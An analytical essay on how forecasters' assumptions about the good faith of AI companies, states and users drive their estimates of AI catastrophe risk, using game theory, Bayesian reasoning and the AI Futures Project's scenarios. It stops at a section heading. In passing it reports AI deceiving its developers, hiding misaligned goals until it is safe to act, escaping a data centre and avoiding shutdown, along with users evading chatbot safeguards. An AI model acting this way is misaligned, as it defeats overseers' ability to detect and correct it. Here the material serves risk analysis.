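# How assumptions about actors' good faith drive divergent AI risk forecasts

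## What it means to assume good or bad faith

Anyone who forecasts how much harm artificial intelligence (AI) will do must also forecast how people will act, including the companies that build it, the governments that regulate it and everyone who uses it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepts that the risks will never reach zero but says that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". Eli Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He wrote that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that he would rather let governments block a model than trust companies to weigh the dangers of their own work.

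Part of that quarrel is technical. Lifland does not believe that researchers are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, that is, how to get an AI far more capable than the best humans to pursue the goals its developers intended. The rest is about people, because "with the right choices" is a condition, and someone has to judge how likely companies and states are to meet it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei mostly asserts, and hardly argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. That "if" contains a good-faith assumption, which is a premise, stated or not, about whether an actor will keep its word and avoid harm when doing so is against its interests and nobody can check.

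Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", but he trusts his rivals less than the phrase suggests. The strategy relies on what he describes as market-like forces. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This would work even on a rival that cared only about hiring. So even a single optimistic essay mixes different assumptions about how an AI company behaves.

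### Three models of an actor

A cooperative actor makes sacrifices to reduce a shared risk and reports honestly without anyone forcing it to. A self-interested actor wishes nobody harm, but does whatever benefits it most given its rivals, the rules and the chance of getting caught. An adversarial actor sets out to harm, deceive or dominate others, and looks for ways around safeguards. Each description can fit a company, a government or an individual.

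| | Cooperative | Self-interested | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Postpones a profitable release to repair a flaw that no outsider has spotted | Repairs the flaw if an auditor would probably find it, and otherwise ships | Keeps the flaw as a secret way into its customers' systems |
| State | Observes an agreed limit on AI training even in a data centre that no inspector knows about | Observes the limit for as long as a breach would cost more than it gained | Signs the agreement to slow its rival down, and trains in secret |
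| User | Finds a way past a chatbot's safeguards and reports it to the maker | Has the chatbot write an essay for a course that forbids it, if the teacher is unlikely to notice | Splits a request for weapon instructions across several accounts so that no single one looks suspicious |

Under close inspection, a cooperative developer and a self-interested one behave the same way. They act differently only when they find a flaw that nobody else knows about, which is why so much of the argument over AI risk concerns what happens where outsiders can't see. A self-interested user and an adversarial one differ in how they respond to an obstacle. The student gives up once the trouble outweighs the grade, while the would-be attacker keeps looking for a way around a refusal, so a safeguard that stops nearly every student may only delay the attacker. These types are simplified models. A real company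 employs people of every sort, and it may fit one type when little money is at stake and another when a great deal is.

### Motive, competence and constraint

What an actor does depends on its motives, on whether it is competent enough to carry them out, and on the constraints that laws, rivals, staff and customers place on it. Amodei's account of how humans might lose control of a model includes all three. He writes that the risk depends on how carefully developers train the model and how well they can look inside it, which are matters of competence, and on whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold it back, which covers motive and constraint. A well-meaning laboratory may release a deceptive model because it cannot tell it from an honest one. The threat of being shut down by a regulator may also lead a ruthless laboratory to withhold a dangerous model.

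Robert Kagan and John Scholz addressed this problem in business regulation in *The "Criminology of the Corporation" and Regulatory Enforcement Strategies* (1984). They drew on interviews with American inspectors and managers, in trades from steel founding to nursing homes, and found three working theories of why firms break rules. The first treats the firm as an amoral calculator, which complies when that is profitable. The second treats it as a political citizen, which complies unless it thinks a rule is unreasonable. The third treats it as incompetent, willing to comply but lacking the equipment or knowledge. *Regulatory Monitoring of Fortified Foods* applies these theories to food production, where some producers try to add the nutrients the law requires but fail because they lack laboratory capacity.

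Each theory has its own remedy: penalties for the calculator, negotiation for the citizen and teaching for the incompetent. Kagan and Scholz argued that using the wrong remedy does damage. Enforcement officials told them that inspectors visited three large Californian oil refineries almost every day, yet the refineries' violation rates differed sharply. Since all three faced much the same scrutiny, the difference probably lay in what their managers wanted or were able to do. Kagan and Scholz also repeated a nuclear critic's complaint that the film *The China Syndrome* portrayed a power company's chairman as an ogre when an idiot would have been more realistic.

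The distinction between good and bad faith changes a forecast. Suppose a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, skips a safety test it had promised to run. If it skipped the test to save money, it will do so again whenever testing would cost more than the scandal. If its engineers thought the test was pointless, they will probably say so, and a fine will make them more set in their view. If nobody noticed that the test was due, a better checklist will help much more than a fine.

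None of these firms is adversarial in the table's sense. The further ahead the calculator looks, the more it behaves like the good citizen, as Kagan and Scholz concede. Their example is Ford, which had to recall its 1971 Pintos in 1978 because several had exploded in collisions. Ford had already corrected the design in later models, yet it lost far more in sales of new Pintos than it spent on the recall. A manager who foresaw those losses would have built a safer car in 1971 even without caring about anyone's safety.

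### Who, if anyone, intends the harm

Researchers also use motive to divide AI risk into categories. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper names four areas of risk, distinguished partly by which actor, if any, has bad intent.

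In misuse, the adversary is the user, such as a hacker who gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Shah and colleagues give the example of a confident answer that passes human checking even though the system knows it is wrong. They use "knowingly" broadly enough to include an instinctive bias picked up in training. Mistakes have no adversary. For example, an AI agent running a power grid burns out a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Incentives and culture drive structural risks, which arise between many people, organisations and AI systems when changing one party's conduct would not have prevented the harm.

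Both misuse and misalignment are defined by the developer's intent. A company that deliberately turned its own model on the public would fall under neither, because the developer would have wanted the harm. Shah and colleagues say that their risk areas overlap and leave things out, but a forecaster who adds up the risk estimates for each area will have assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the developer means well.

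Self-interested actors appear mostly among the structural risks, for example when companies each reduce testing because the others have. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their plan, arguing that these call for new norms and institutions that a developer can hardly supply. They also leave out mistakes, because ordinary safety engineering already makes severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. Their plan therefore covers only the two areas that involve an adversary. This scope is sensible for an engineering team, though a forecast limited to the same areas would be lopsided.

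### Supposing every man a knave

One old response to uncertainty about motive is to plan for the worst. In *Of the Independency of Parliament*, David Hume endorsed the maxim that whoever designs a constitution should suppose every man a knave who pursues only private interest. The National Constitution Center dates the essay to 1741 and notes that Alexander Hamilton took the phrase from it. Hume's knave is self-interested rather than adversarial, so a good constitution can use his interest to make him serve the public. Without such checks, Hume wrote, people could rely only on their rulers' goodwill, which he considered no security at all.

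Hume thought it strange that the maxim should be "true in politics" and yet "false in fact". He attributed this to how people behave in groups. Honour restrains a person who acts alone, but someone who acts for a party can count on its approval for whatever advances the common interest, and soon learns to despise what opponents say. And because a senate decides by majority vote, self-interest need only sway the majority for the whole senate to act as though it had no honest member. The same reasoning applies to a company full of conscientious engineers, which may make very different decisions from those most of them would make alone.

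Hume's essay also gives a reason not to use the maxim as a prediction. The House of Commons then controlled the money and could have stripped the Crown of its powers one at a time, as Hume supposed Cicero or Tacitus would have expected. It held back because taking those powers was against the interest of most members. The Crown had offices to hand out, and with those and the votes of honest members it could always win a majority. A safeguard designer who assumes that everyone is a knave risks little more than the burden of extra checks, but a forecaster who assumes the same still has to find out what each knave in the institution wants, and will often overestimate the harm.

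### Reading motive from conduct

In international relations, offensive realists hold that states have to assume the worst about each other, which drives even harmless ones into conflict. In the political scientist Andrew Kydd's models, by contrast, each state is unsure whether the other is security-seeking or greedy. A security-seeking state prefers to return cooperation, while a greedy one prefers to exploit it. Trust is the probability one state assigns to the other being security-seeking, and cooperation makes sense once that probability passes a threshold. Being security-seeking is a weaker requirement than the one in the cooperative model above, since a security-seeking state need not give anything up for the common good when its rival will not.

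A state can change another's estimate of its motives by sending a costly signal, an act that a state with other motives would be unwilling to take. The standard example is reducing one's own arsenal. Kydd showed in 2000 that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation, and he used the result to interpret Mikhail Gorbachev's conduct at the end of the Cold War. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, and the results supported the direction of its signalling effects. Lifland similarly proposes that the United States pause its AI research partly to "signal seriousness to China".

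How far an act should move an observer follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability:

odds after the act = odds before the act × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a cooperative actor would take a given action, divided by the probability that a self-interested one would. Suppose an observer thinks a firm is equally likely to be either, so the odds are 1 to 1, and that 60% of cooperative firms would open their laboratories to outside inspectors, compared with 30% of self-interested firms. If the firm does so, the ratio is 2, the odds become 2 to 1, and the probability that the firm is cooperative rises from 50% to 67%. A sceptic who began at 20% would reach only 33%. If the firm doesn't admit inspectors, the ratio is 40% over 70%, and the first observer's probability falls to 36%. That drop should be smaller where inspection would expose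 even a cooperative firm to theft or to a rival, because fewer cooperative firms would then allow it.

Cheap talk, meaning statements a speaker loses nothing by making, has a likelihood ratio close to 1. If 95% of cooperative firms and 90% of self-interested firms would announce that safety comes first, the announcement raises an observer's confidence that a firm is cooperative from 50% to about 51%. Five such announcements would raise it only to 57%, even if they were independent of each other. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* describes an exception. When investors and traders will spend heavily to prepare for cooperation that a leader has promised, a leader who does not mean it may be unwilling to mislead them, in which case the promise alone is informative. Something like this might apply to what an AI company tells its shareholders, but only to the extent that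 misleading them would hurt the company.

Anthropic's recent conduct shows how hard the ratio is to estimate. Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said the main reasons were to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the files that contain what it has learned. He called the delay very substantial, given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group calculates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Both claims can be true, because the strength of a signal depends on what the sender gives up, even if the action does little for everyone else.

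It is harder to estimate how many self-interested companies would also have delayed training. Some would have, since weights are valuable property and a reputation for caution helps with legislators and investors. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, pointed out that the announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. On the other side, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) argued that the delay was one of several costly steps, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. Starting from even odds, a reader who thinks a good-faith company was twice as likely as a self-interested one to delay ends at a 67% probability of good faith, and a reader who thinks it was 1.2 times as likely ends at 55%.

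Constraint also pushes the ratio towards 1. While a regulator is watching, or while a state is too weak to break an agreement safely, all types behave alike, so good conduct is poor evidence of how they will act once the pressure lifts. A patient adversary may also make sacrifices to win trust that it can abuse later. Suppose an observer thinks an actor is equally likely to be cooperative, merely self-interested or a patient adversary, and then sees it do something that 60% of cooperative actors, 30% of self-interested ones and 60% of patient adversaries would do. The chance that the actor is merely self-interested falls to 20% and the other two rise to 40% each, so the act does not help the observer tell a cooperative actor from a patient adversary.

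## How the assumption moves a probability estimate

People who work on AI risk often boil their view down to one number, which they call p(doom): the probability that AI kills everyone or permanently takes control away from humanity. To bring out the forecast of conduct inside such a number, list the ways in which companies and governments might behave, estimate how likely each one is, and then estimate the risk of catastrophe if they do behave that way. The overall risk is a weighted sum:

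overall risk = Σ (probability of a pattern of behaviour × risk given that pattern)

Σ means "add up over all the patterns". The patterns must not overlap and must cover every possibility, so that their probabilities (the weights) add up to 100%. A good-faith assumption mostly affects the weights, while the difficulty of aligning a powerful AI mostly affects the conditional risks (the risk given each pattern).

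### From a decade of cooperation to almost no effort

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) set out five plans in descending order of the political will they need. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation provides ten years for safety work. Under Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for safety work. Under Plan C, the leading company uses its lead of two to nine months to work on misalignment before handing the work over to AI systems. Under Plan D, there is little institutional concern, and a small team inside a company does what it can with a limited share of the computing power. Under Plan E, which the title omits, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, and the remaining task is to build political will.

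Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Plan E doesn't require any company or government to wish anyone harm, so indifference alone could explain the whole increase. The plans also mix types of actor. Plan D has a few cooperative employees inside a self-interested company, and a government might adopt Plan A only because it feared losing control of AI. The weight a forecaster gives Plan A is therefore the probability that states act together for any reason, and even a forecaster who thinks every state is selfish can consider that likely.

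A simplified case leaves out the middle plans and has only two patterns, a cooperative one with a 7% risk and an uncooperative one with a 75% risk. A trusting forecaster who puts 80% on cooperation gets 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 75%, or about 21%. A distrustful one who puts 20% on cooperation gets about 61%. Their survey answers would be 40 points apart even though they agree on every technical question. A third forecaster, a technical pessimist, trusts the actors as much as the first does but thinks alignment is much harder.

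| Forecaster | Chance of cooperation | Risk with cooperation | Risk without it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 80% | 7% | 75% | 21% |
| Distrustful | 20% | 7% | 75% | 61% |
| Technical pessimist | 80% | 40% | 90% | 50% |

The good-faith assumption changes an estimate more when the gap between the two conditional risks is larger. For the first two forecasters the gap is 68 points, so every ten points of probability they shift away from cooperation adds 6.8 points to the total. For the technical pessimist, the same shift adds only 5 points. Someone who believed that superintelligence would kill everyone however carefully people built it would have no gap, so their p(doom) would not depend on whether they trusted the companies.

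### Splitting a disagreement in two

The same arithmetic can show how much of a disagreement is about people. For any two forecasters:

difference in overall risk = Σ (difference in weight × average conditional risk) + Σ (average weight × difference in conditional risk)

Each average is the mean of the two forecasters' figures for that pattern. The first sum is the part of the gap that comes from expectations about behaviour, and the second is the part that comes from the conditional risks. The 41-point gap between the trusting and the distrustful forecaster comes entirely from expectations about behaviour. The 29-point gap between the trusting forecaster and the technical pessimist comes entirely from the conditional risks.

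The distrustful forecaster's estimate (61%) is only 11 points above the technical pessimist's (50%) because two large disagreements mostly cancel out. The difference in their weights alone would put the distrustful forecaster 35 points higher, while the difference in their conditional risks alone would put that forecaster 24 points lower. Two people with similar p(doom)s may therefore want entirely different policies, and a survey that collects only the totals would not show this difference.

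The weight an observer puts on a pattern, such as cooperation, is also easily confused with trust in one actor. Suppose cooperation requires five frontier developers to act in good faith, and an observer gives each an independent 50% chance of doing so. The chance that all five do is about 3%, so with a 7% risk under cooperation and 75% without it, the overall risk is 73%. If one developer then does something that raises the observer's confidence in it to 67%, the overall risk falls by less than a point. If the observer still gives each developer a 50% chance but expects either all five to act in good faith or none, say because one law binds them all, the chance of cooperation is 50% and the overall risk is 41%.

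### A deal that might happen and might fail

Real forecasts are messier. One comes from a July 2026 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, with Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project. His group had just published a proposal for a verified deal between the United States and China to slow AI down. Kokotajlo said that the authors' estimates of the chance that something like it happens range from about 5% to 20%. Even if it does, he puts the chance of "total catastrophe" at roughly 15%. He likens the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone, which matches his estimate closely, since one chamber in six is about 17%.

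The low weight follows from a low opinion of how the companies will behave. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's proposal, Kokotajlo and five co-authors write that they do not expect the leader of the race to slow down unilaterally. Their best guess is that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind understand the danger and go ahead anyway, perhaps because they see themselves as a lesser evil than their rivals. Each could then be racing because they trust their own good faith but doubt everyone else's. Anthropic's recent delay to pretraining is a small exception to this prediction.

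With weights like these, the deal adds at most 3 points (20% × 15%) to the total risk. Kokotajlo also told 80,000 Hours that loss of control is more likely than not under current race conditions. If the risk without a deal is 50%, the lowest round figure compatible with that, raising the chance of a deal from 5% to 20% lowers the overall risk by only five points, from 48% to 43%.

Kokotajlo's 15% is not directly comparable with Greenblatt's 7%. Greenblatt's figure is for a takeover by AI, while Kokotajlo's "total catastrophe" could also cover harm that people do to each other with obedient AI. In one of the war games that Kokotajlo's group ran, the players aligned the AIs, and the American president then became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. That outcome would not count as an AI takeover. Globaia's *How It Could Go* arranges 26 possible futures by how much control humans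 keep and how much wellbeing results, and anyone who states a p(doom) has to decide which of those futures count as doom.

The conditions differ too. Kokotajlo's 15% is conditional on states adopting the deal, which is a weaker condition than their keeping it. He thinks the most likely way for it to fail is that regulators do a bad job and approve dangerous systems they believe are safe. The next most likely is that the deal breaks down, perhaps because a war over Taiwan ends the sharing of information. His figure therefore includes the risk of honest incompetence and some risk of bad faith. A forecaster who borrowed the 15% and added a separate allowance for cheating would count the same danger twice.

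### Filling in every branch

Lifland, another co-author, estimated the outcome under each of the project's main courses. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports these estimates and the odds that five co-authors give each course. Lifland stated the chance of avoiding a takeover, but the table below shows the risk of one. The letters do not match Greenblatt's.

| Course of action | Risk of takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Authors' odds that it happens |
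|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 28% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China's AI programme to gain time | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 55% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 60% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 75% | 10% | 25–50% |

Within the authors' ranges, the most optimistic set of weights gives every course except the race its highest odds. That leaves 25% for the race and 0% for "other", the category in which they include an indefinite halt. With Lifland's conditional risks, the formula then gives an overall takeover risk of 56%. The most pessimistic set also gives "other" 0%, but puts 50% on the race and 3% on the international slowdown, which raises the risk to 65%. The authors' disagreement about what companies and governments will do therefore changes the estimate by at most nine percentage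 points, because none of the five gives the international slowdown more than a 15% chance. A reader who shared Lifland's technical views but put 80% on the international slowdown and 20% on the race would get 37%.

These collaborators differ more about the conditional risks. Assuming strong international cooperation, Greenblatt put the risk of takeover at 7% in October 2025, and Lifland puts it at 28%. Part of the gap may come from how much time each expects cooperation to provide. Greenblatt's plan allows ten years for safety work, while Lifland expects about six years between AI that can automate coding and AI capable of a takeover. Both give 75% for the scenario with the least safety effort, but Greenblatt's scenario has almost none, while Lifland's is a race in which companies still spend at least 1% of their resources on safety.

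The effect of assuming good faith also depends on which outcome is being forecast. In Lifland's estimates, moving from the race to the deal lowers the risk of takeover by 47 percentage points but raises the chance of a great future by only 32, to 42%.

News can change the weights faster than any other part of the estimate, and the authors' weights have changed. Hamamoto took 3% to 15% for the deal from the written supplements, which the group has revised since July. That is slightly lower than the 5% to 20% Kokotajlo gave in conversation. In a podcast for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Kokotajlo explained what had already led him to change his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt the plan.

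### How much real disagreement is about behaviour

The AI Futures Project is a small group of like-minded people. An older experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute covers a wider disagreement. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 AI sceptics and 11 people who were worried about AI, and asked them to find out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the sceptics as nine superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction) and two experts on the subject. The concerned participants were all experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

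Few participants changed sides. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Rosenberg and colleagues identified four main sources of the disagreement. One was how adequately each group expected society to respond to the danger. The others were how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, and whether killing every human would remain difficult.

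Differences in trust in society cannot explain much of a gap that wide. An overall estimate is a weighted average of the conditional risks, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. Nobody who accepted Greenblatt's conditional risks could get below 7%, however much they trusted the actors. Even if the risk were zero with cooperation and 25% without it, a sceptic would have to be 99.5% sure of cooperation to reach 0.12%, and few people are that sure of anything about governments. Most of the gap in 2023 must have come from disagreement about the conditional risks.

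Expectations about society still mattered, but they were tied to expectations about speed. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. Their median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, against 2045 for the concerned group. That gives governments four more centuries to react, which might be enough even for a selfish and slow one. The two groups' forecasts were much closer over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would do severe harm, which included extinction and great losses of population or wellbeing.

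The participants also searched for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers should bring the groups' views closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of participants. Both groups favoured mainly technical questions. The sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and power-seeking AI, and the concerned group's about alignment research.

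That may be because the sceptics missed part of the case against them. One reader of the summary on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the concerned group began its case with the claim that "non-extinction requires many things to go right", some of them unlikely. The sceptics' version of that case left this out. The claim is partly about whether companies and states will do their jobs, and the two groups may have argued about that less than about the AI itself. However, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups could generally summarise each other's arguments well.

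A newer panel from the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that events can change people's views where argument did not. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey from April and May 2026 that repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Panellists used a scale on which electricity scores 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the difference between the groups roughly halved in nine months. However, the scale measures only the size of the impact, not whether it is good or bad.

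The groups remain further apart on whether the effects will be good. About 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. Different timelines can hardly explain why superforecasters are more hopeful than experts, because their median date for AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at desk work is 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. Superforecasters may trust people more to handle the technology well, or they may think it is less dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute's published highlights include no estimates of catastrophic risk and no forecasts conditional on what companies or governments do. To separate the two explanations, a survey would have to ask each panellist how likely companies and governments are to act in particular ways, and how high the risk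 would be in each case.

### When conduct depends on difficulty

Until someone runs such a survey, the conditional risks are individual judgements. According to Hamamoto, Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise figures, though he is confident that the international deal is substantially better than courses B to D. Greenblatt, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2040* together, so their estimates are not independent. Events will also do little to test the estimates, because only one course of action will be taken. If the deal has a 5% to 20% chance of happening, there is an 80% to 95% chance that nobody will see how it would have turned out. Even if it happens, one outcome could not distinguish a 15% risk from a 7% or a 28% one.

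A subtler problem is that behaviour and technical difficulty may be correlated. Rosenberg and colleagues had this problem with their cruxes. They did not know how closely the answers to different questions would be linked, so they could not work out how people would react to several answers at once.

Suppose, as an invented example, that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that the overall chance of cooperation is 50%. If alignment is easy, the risk is 2% with cooperation and 20% without. If it is hard, the risk is 30% with cooperation and 90% without. The overall risk can still vary considerably, depending on whether actors are more likely to cooperate when alignment is easy or when it is hard.

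| When actors cooperate | Chance of cooperation if alignment is easy | Chance if it is hard | Risk given cooperation | Risk given no cooperation | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regardless of difficulty | 50% | 50% | 16% | 55% | 36% |
| Mostly when the danger is great | 20% | 80% | 24% | 34% | 29% |
| Mostly when safety is cheap | 80% | 20% | 8% | 76% | 42% |

If actors cooperate mostly when the danger is great, cooperation appears to achieve little, because the cases with cooperation were more dangerous to begin with. If they cooperate mostly when safety is easy to achieve, cooperation appears to reduce the risk greatly. The risk is then 8% with cooperation and 76% without it, which is very close to Greenblatt's figures. The technical assumptions are the same in every row, and if someone could make the actors cooperate regardless of difficulty, the risk would be 16% in all three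 cases. A campaigner who expected a successful campaign to reduce the risk to 8% would therefore underestimate it by half.

So "the risk given cooperation" can mean either the risk after learning that the actors have cooperated or the risk after somebody has made them cooperate. The weighted sum requires the first meaning. Lifland's estimates are closer to the second, since they are conditional on each course being attempted from early 2029, whatever the reason. The range of 56% to 65% above is therefore correct only if the choice of course is not evidence of how hard alignment is.

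There are reasons to expect a correlation in either direction. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that in the roughly one hundred war games his group has run so far, national leaders often let matters get out of hand and then reversed course, usually too late, after a particular shock such as an AI escaping from its data centre. That looks like cooperation in response to danger, although the games are not evidence of how hard alignment is, because the person playing the AIs decides whether they are aligned. Harder safety problems may also make companies less willing to address them. A company with a lead of a few months can spend weeks solving a safety problem and still be ahead, but it would have to give up the lead to solve one that takes years.

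If an AI conceals the danger it poses, that danger might not lead to cooperation at all. Kokotajlo thinks a few months will not be enough, mainly because a capable AI with the wrong goals might realise that they are wrong and hide them until it no longer needed to. A hard problem would then look easy, and even leaders willing to stop at the first sign of danger would not see one.

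## When self-interested rivals slow down and when they race

A self-interested company or state races only if it expects to do better by racing, which depends on the payoffs and on what it thinks its rival will do. A forecaster can therefore assume that actors are selfish without concluding that a race is more likely than not.

### The trust threshold

Imagine two rivals, each deciding whether to race towards a powerful AI or hold back. Each cares only about its own payoff, which depends on both decisions:

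| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | R | S |
| Race | T | P |

Suppose that R is greater than T, so an actor would rather join in its rival's restraint than exploit it. Suppose also that P is greater than S, so it would rather race than be the only one to hold back. If it thinks the rival will restrain with probability p, it can expect pR + (1 − p)S from restraint and pT + (1 − p)P from racing. Restraint therefore pays when

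p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

With R = 10, T = 8, P = 2 and S = −4, the threshold is 6/8, or 75%. Two actors who are each 70% sure that the other will hold back will both race and get 2, although both could have had 10. Suppose that inspectors would report a breach early enough for the victim to catch up, which raises S to 0. The threshold falls to 50%, and the same two actors hold back, even though they are as self-interested as before.

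Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag together but can catch only a hare alone. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither player gains by changing course alone. If T is greater than R and P is still greater than S, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and no level of trust is enough to make restraint the better choice. With T at 12 in the example, even an actor certain that its rival would hold back would race to take advantage of that restraint.

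People often assume that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that this is true only if the danger is small. Let the outcome in which nobody builds superintelligence be worth 0, winning be worth W, and doom cost D. The winner's AI decides everyone's fate. Building alone is then worse than mutual restraint when the probability of doom is above

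W / (W + D)

If doom is as bad as winning is good, the crossover between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt is at a 50% chance of doom. If doom is nine times as bad, the crossover is at 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, at 1%. The formula doesn't include how bad it is to lose to a rival, so fear of the rival's victory cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

But that fear raises the amount of trust required. The next table applies the trust threshold to the same game, where winning is worth 1, doom is a loss of 9, and each side is equally likely to win if both race.

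| Chance that the winner's AI causes doom | Trust needed if losing costs 1 | Trust needed if losing costs 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 44% | 80% |
| 50% | 11% | 38% |

A state that considers its rival's victory as bad as extinction needs to be 80% sure that the rival will slow down before doing so itself, while a less hostile state in the same situation would need to be only 44% sure. The payoffs also depend on whose interests count. One commenter on the post pointed out that for an individual leader, building superintelligence quickly could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. A leader who thinks this way may value winning far more than the country does.

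### Why a shared catastrophe may fail to deter

The idea that competition overrides caution has been in the literature for a decade. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled developers who make a single choice about how much safety to give up for speed. The pressure to finish first leads them to skimp on safety, and they may skimp more if they know too much about each other's progress. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) added market structure in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting a fixed pool among more firms shifts the balance towards speed. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a negative expected value for them.

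Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, explains how rational players could end up in that position. Two states compete to be the first to deploy AGI. The leader pays a cost I and, with probability q, gets an aligned AI worth V. Otherwise the AI is misaligned and both states lose D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

leader's payoff = qV − (1 − q)D − I

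follower's payoff = −(1 − q)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − q)D, is the same in both lines because waiting does not protect a state from its rival's mistake. The term therefore cancels out when a state compares leading with following, and leading is better whenever qV exceeds I, however large D is.

Suppose the cost is 10, the chance of alignment is 80%, and a catastrophe means a loss of 200 for each side (all invented numbers). Leading is better than following once V passes 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only above 62.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". A state there deploys at an expected loss because it expects to lose even more by coming second. At a V of 40, for example, the leader can expect −18 and the follower −40. If the catastrophe means a loss of 400 for each side, the region still starts at 12.5 but extends to 112.5.

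Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. Since the state expects to suffer a war only if it strikes, the prospect of a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

The cancellation depends on the premise that if one state waits, the other will deploy. Tan states this premise, describing a race already under way in which the opponent accelerates by default. But if neither state deploys, each gets 0, which is better than the −18 from deploying while the other waits. With R = 0, T = −18, S = −40, and P = −29 (the average of leading and following), the trust threshold is 38%, meaning that a state should wait if it is at least 38% sure that its rival will too. With the larger catastrophe, the threshold falls to 16%. Tan's result therefore applies to states that have already ruled out restraint by their rivals. Once there is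 some chance that the rival will hold back, the size of the catastrophe does affect the decision, and a larger one makes restraint easier.

Tan draws the same conclusion about warning shots, limited disasters that many people expect to frighten the rivals into cooperating. A warning shot that only raises everyone's estimate of D doesn't change the comparison between leading and following, so Tan expects the race to continue unless governments respond by changing the payoffs. But people might also conclude from a disaster that alignment is less likely to work. If their estimate of q fell from 80% to 50%, the value at which leading beats following would rise from 12.5 to 20, so even Tan's model would predict a modest delay.

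Concern for humanity can speed up a race when an actor distrusts its rivals. Suppose a state believes its own AI has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's has only a 70% chance. Deploying first then has an extra benefit, which Tan calls the saviour premium, equal to the difference between the two probabilities multiplied by D. If D is 200, the premium is 20, which is more than the cost of 10, so the state would deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing to it. Because the premium grows with D, a larger potential catastrophe speeds up the race, and so does a warning shot. Company heads who race as the lesser evil, as Kokotajlo suspects they may, are reasoning this way, and they can be in more of a hurry than those who care only about money.

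### Changing the payoffs

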